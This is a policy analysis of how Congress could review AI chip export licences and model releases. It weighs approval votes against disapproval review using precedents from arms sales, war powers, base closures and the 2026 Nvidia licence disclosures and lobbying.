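A fixed computing threshold for models, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the July version of FRONTIER, tends to become too lax. If the computing needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a model at the threshold today could be matched in two years with about a ninth as much computing, and the new model would escape review. The default outcome when Congress doesn't act makes no difference for a model that is never reviewed, so an agency needs the power to lower the threshold immediately. Congress could still require its own vote to raise it.

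Approving exports by class would do more to make an approval requirement workable. Congress could vote once a year on which chips may go to which kinds of buyer, and up to what total. One resolution would take at most 11 hours of the Senate's time instead of 660. Anything outside the class would stay barred until Congress approved it separately. A dangerous buyer might fit the class, so the department should still notify Congress of each large licence, and Congress should be able to disapprove it.

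Provisional approval lets an action begin before Congress votes, but lapses unless Congress extends it. It therefore suits only actions that officials can reverse, such as renting computing power to a foreign company. It would not work for publishing a model's weights, which cannot be recalled. For a single hosted model, it would do more to keep the law consistent than to prevent harm, because many users would have moved to a newer model after 90 days.

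The average approved licence covered about 42,000 chips, so the department could release 10,000 provisionally and hold the rest for a vote. Two rules in the arms sales law are also worth copying. The chair and senior minority member of a foreign affairs committee can jointly request 30 days' notice before a weapons shipment, which lets Congress review the sale again long after the first review. If the seller upgrades the weapons before delivery, the president must report the change at least 45 days before delivery. A chip law could apply the same rule when a seller substitutes a faster chip.

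In an emergency, halting a model carries very different risks from releasing one. If an official wrongly halts a hosted model, the official can let the developer turn it back on the next day. The power to halt therefore needs no vote beforehand, and it fits a system in which models are released unless someone stops them.

An emergency release is an exception to an approval requirement, and it would defeat that requirement if it were too easy to invoke. Presidents have used emergency waivers for arms that were far from delivery. The law could limit emergency releases to hosted access for named users, such as a hospital or a military unit, and end that access after 30 days. The exception should not cover model weights or chip shipments, since they would already have been released or delivered before Congress could vote on them.

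## Who answers for the decision

Supporters of approval votes expect them to make members of Congress responsible for what they allow. If a chip sale needs Congress's approval, every member who votes yes shares the blame if the chips turn up in a Chinese weapons laboratory. Under disapproval review, a member can vote against a sale that will go ahead anyway, or say nothing. The argument is partly right, because a recorded vote does expose members to blame. But neither procedure guarantees a recorded vote, and members have kept quiet under both.

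### When voters can assign blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. He listed eight ways to avoid blame, including two that disapproval review makes easy: keeping a question off the agenda and passing the decision to someone else.

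R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) explains when voters blame their member of Congress for a decision. They have to notice an effect, connect it to something the government did, and see what their own member contributed. An approval vote records the member's part in the decision, but it doesn't make the effect visible. The harm from a chip sale might take years to appear, and much of it could stay classified.

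Congress's own pay is a good test of whether members can avoid blame by not acting, because they wanted the money but did not want to vote for it. In the 1980s a pay rise recommended by the president took effect after 30 days unless Congress enacted a joint resolution against it. In 1987 the Senate voted in time to reject one, but the House waited until the day after the deadline and then rejected it by voice vote, so members got the rise and could say they had opposed it. In 1989 House leaders again meant to let the deadline pass, this time on a rise of 51 percent, but after a public outcry the House voted it down by 380 to 48. Letting the deadline pass protected members only while few people were paying attention.

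Later that year Congress changed the law so that such recommendations would need a recorded vote of approval. No president has sent one since.

A vote in favour can hurt a member of Congress. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, in *One Vote Out of Step?* (2012), found that House Democrats who voted for the 2010 health care law did worse at the next election than those who did not. Their simulations suggest that the party may have lost its majority because of the law. But few voters will follow a chip licence as closely as they followed health care.

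Members can also avoid a vote under an approval requirement. In 2013 President Obama asked Congress to approve strikes on Syria. A Senate committee agreed by 10 votes to 7, but neither house had voted by the time a deal on Syria's chemical weapons made the question less urgent. When Congress does approve something, a voice vote leaves no record of who supported it, and a single vote on thirty sales lets a member deny that she supported any particular one. A law meant to make members responsible would have to require a recorded vote on each large sale.

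Sometimes the procedure is meant to help members avoid blame, which is a reasonable purpose. Congress found it nearly impossible to close military bases one at a time, so it let an independent commission draw up lists that took effect unless Congress disapproved. All five lists between 1988 and 2005 took effect. Members whose districts lost a base could vote against the list without stopping the closure, and 85 representatives voted against the last one. A limit on AI training that hurt a few large employers might need the same protection.

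### Votes that cannot win

In December 2015 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to repeal much of the health care law, knowing that President Obama would veto the bill. In July 2017, when President Trump was ready to sign a repeal, the Senate rejected a very similar bill by 45 to 55. Six Republicans who had voted for the first bill voted against the second. Circumstances had changed a little between the two votes, but it is hard to find a cleaner comparison of how senators vote when they expect a veto and when they don't.

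Those six were about 12 percent of the original 52. If the same share of the 53 senators who voted in 2019 against bomb production in Saudi Arabia were voting for show, no real majority opposed that sale. One case is not enough to estimate reliably how many votes are for show, but it is a reason to view lopsided votes of disapproval with some suspicion.

A resolution that is bound to fail can still hurt the president politically. In *The Politics of Blame* (2001), Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty modelled a Congress that passes bills to provoke vetoes that make the president look extreme. They also found that presidents' approval ratings tended to fall after vetoes.

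Presidents also seem to adjust before Congress acts. William Howell and Jon Pevehouse, in *While Dangers Gather* (2007), counted American uses of force between 1945 and 2000 and examined presidents' responses to thousands of foreign crises. When the other party held more seats in Congress, presidents ordered fewer large deployments and responded to crises less often and more slowly. The number of small deployments did not follow this pattern. Douglas Kriner's *After the Rubicon* (2010) reports that hearings and critical votes tended to shorten military operations even when they did not bind the president.

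This is better evidence of Congress's influence than the few known concessions on arms sales, but it doesn't favour either default. Both books measure opposition in Congress, and a president can anticipate that opposition whatever the review law requires. If the pattern carries over to chips, a president facing a hostile Congress would hold back the very large sales and let the smaller ones through, which would give sellers another reason to split their orders.

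### Sixty days and the word "hostilities"

The War Powers Resolution should be the strictest check, because it requires a military operation to stop after about 60 days unless Congress votes to authorize it. In practice, presidents have largely decided for themselves whether the limit applies.

Presidents have sent Congress well over a hundred reports under the War Powers Resolution. Only one, in 1975, cited the clause that starts the 60-day clock, and the operation it covered was already over. Presidents usually describe their reports as "consistent with" the resolution, which does not commit them to anything.

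Congress has often avoided deciding too. The House's votes on two air campaigns were as follows.

| Operation | Vote to authorize it | Vote to withdraw | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999 | 213–213, so it failed | 139–290 | The bombing went on for 78 days |
| Libya, 2011 | 123–295 | 148–265 | The operation lasted about seven months |

In both cases the House refused to support the operation and refused to end it. Members could later deny having approved the operation if it went badly, or having abandoned it if it went well.

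The Obama administration argued that its Libya operation no longer amounted to "hostilities" because it involved no American ground troops and little risk of casualties or escalation. In 2025 the Trump administration told members that its strikes on suspected drug boats were not hostilities either, since the crews could not endanger American forces. The Senate rejected a resolution to stop the strikes by 48 votes to 51. Congress did pass resolutions against involvement in Yemen in 2019 and against hostilities with Iran in 2020, but Trump vetoed both. The law was meant to require Congress's approval, but in practice Congress has to pass a disapproval and then find a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

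An approval requirement for AI would depend on its definitions in the same way. The Commerce Department's November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers foreign data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to Chinese companies. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. Someone has to decide what volume is significant, and whether a cluster of chips used to recommend videos is also used to train models. If sales covered by the rule needed a vote of Congress, officials who wanted a sale would have a strong reason to read the exemption broadly.

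Companies can also design around a definition. In 2022, the United States restricted chip exports based partly on the speed of the chips' connections. Nvidia then made a version with slower connections for China and sold it until the government changed the rule a year later. Such workarounds could be harder to notice with AI models, since the developer is the one who knows how much computing a training run used.

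A chip law has one advantage over the War Powers Resolution because it binds companies, not only the president. A company that ships a covered chip without a valid licence breaks the law, and a later administration could prosecute it. Prosecution becomes much less likely if the Commerce Department has assured the company that its chip isn't covered. Congress could therefore define covered chips by numerical thresholds, and let the defense secretary or the director of national intelligence declare a chip covered even if the Commerce Department disagrees.

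### What Mast published, and what Congress already knew

Voters can't hold anyone responsible for an export licence they don't know about, and the law keeps these licences confidential. That made the documents Brian Mast released on 19 November 2026 unusual. The House Foreign Affairs Committee called them the most detailed disclosure in the history of the 2018 export control law.

The documents also listed buyers and quantities. Baidu had approval for 43,000 chips and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Together with Tencent and Alibaba, they had approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, the former official whose estimates supporters of the chip bill cite, doubted that the Commerce Department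 had done any serious security review. The department replied that its January rule had added significant security requirements for applicants.

Two facts complicate the charge. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after they got their licences. And McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China", but the documents show approvals rather than shipments. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Mast's committee in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Reuters has since found that several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 each.

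The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls gives the chair and the senior minority member of a relevant committee the right to any licence application they ask for. But neither a committee nor a member may disclose confidential information unless "the full committee determines" that withholding it is against the national interest. Mast released the licences under "his authorities" as chairman, according to his announcement, which does not mention a committee vote. If there was none, the release is hard to reconcile with the text of the law. The commerce secretary could also have published the licences if he had found that this served the national interest.

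So Congress had access. While his bill was still in committee, Mast told colleagues that Nvidia wanted to sell millions of chips to Alibaba and Tencent, according to w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act*. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration* (2026) describes how Elizabeth Warren used the same right in July to demand records about another gap, which might let Chinese companies order advanced chips from foreign factories through intermediaries.

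This makes notice alone less valuable. Automatic notice would tell the committees about each sale before the licence was issued, so they would not have to know what to ask for. It would also produce a dated certificate showing what officials believed at the time, which would settle arguments like the one over the Pentagon's list. But if the notice stayed confidential, senators could not tell voters why they objected to a sale, and those who kept quiet would not have to explain their silence. The government announces most large arms sales when it notifies Congress. A chip law could likewise require it to publish the buyer, chip type and quantity, but not prices or technical details that competitors could use.

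### Whom a company has to persuade

Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act in 2025 shows how few people a company may need to persuade. The bill, from Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill that October. Amazon and Microsoft, both large buyers of chips, supported it. Nvidia said the bill would restrict competition to solve a shortage that did not exist, and the White House also opposed it. On 3 December 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump and then, in private, Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Within days negotiators had published a final defence bill without the act, and Trump had announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

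Nobody in either house had to vote against the act. Nvidia and the White House needed the support of only the small group of leaders and committee heads who settled the final text.

Once a rule is in place, the number of people a seller has to persuade depends on what happens if Congress does nothing. If the Commerce Department decides alone, the seller has to persuade the secretary, or a president who will instruct him. Disapproval review adds hardly anyone, because the president can veto a resolution of disapproval, but an approval requirement adds majorities in both houses.

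Personal access therefore matters most under disapproval review. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a campaign of nearly $10.5 million through the industry's trade association. Sources told CBS that he spoke several times a day to officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. If sellers made just $1,000 on each of the 879,868 approved chips, they would earn about 84 times what the campaign cost.

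Huang's access became a liability in November 2026, when he admitted to an affair, reportedly with the suspected Chinese spy, an executive at Nvidia's Singaporean customer Megaspeed. He resigned on 12 November, and Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, reported that Senate leaders from both parties wanted answers. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. He testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, a year to the day after his private meeting with its Republicans. According to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, he accepted that people were smuggling Nvidia's chips into China and said Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. He denied giving the executive any confidential information.

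The hearing also showed how responsibility gets passed from one party to another. Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's job is to comply. Warren asked why the government had let him put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. No senator had to defend a vote on the H200 licences, because there had not been one.

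Such hearings can do some good. Kriner and Eric Schickler, in *Investigating the President* (2014), compared more than 3,500 investigative hearings with opinion polls and found that presidents' approval fell as committees investigated more. In this case, the chip limits that Nvidia had fought for a year entered the defence package on the day of the hearing. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) quotes an AI safety advocate who expected a trade in which Trump would keep Huang at Nvidia and lawmakers would get more control over chips.

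A scandal, though, did what months of access to the licence files had not. Public anger is also a poor basis for judging individual sales. In the week after the hearing, few members would have wanted to vote for any chip sale to China, even a small one to a children's hospital. The fear of blame that lets bad sales through when the public isn't paying attention would, under an approval requirement, also block harmless sales during a public outcry.

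If approval is required but the vote isn't guaranteed, a company that wants to stop a sale needs to persuade only one committee chair to do nothing. Amazon and Microsoft could use that to keep chips in the country, and an AI developer could use it to hold up a rival's model. AI developers can afford to lobby for this. Anthropic alone spent more on federal lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). If a recorded vote were guaranteed, the company would have to win over a majority of one house, and those members would be on record as refusing approval.
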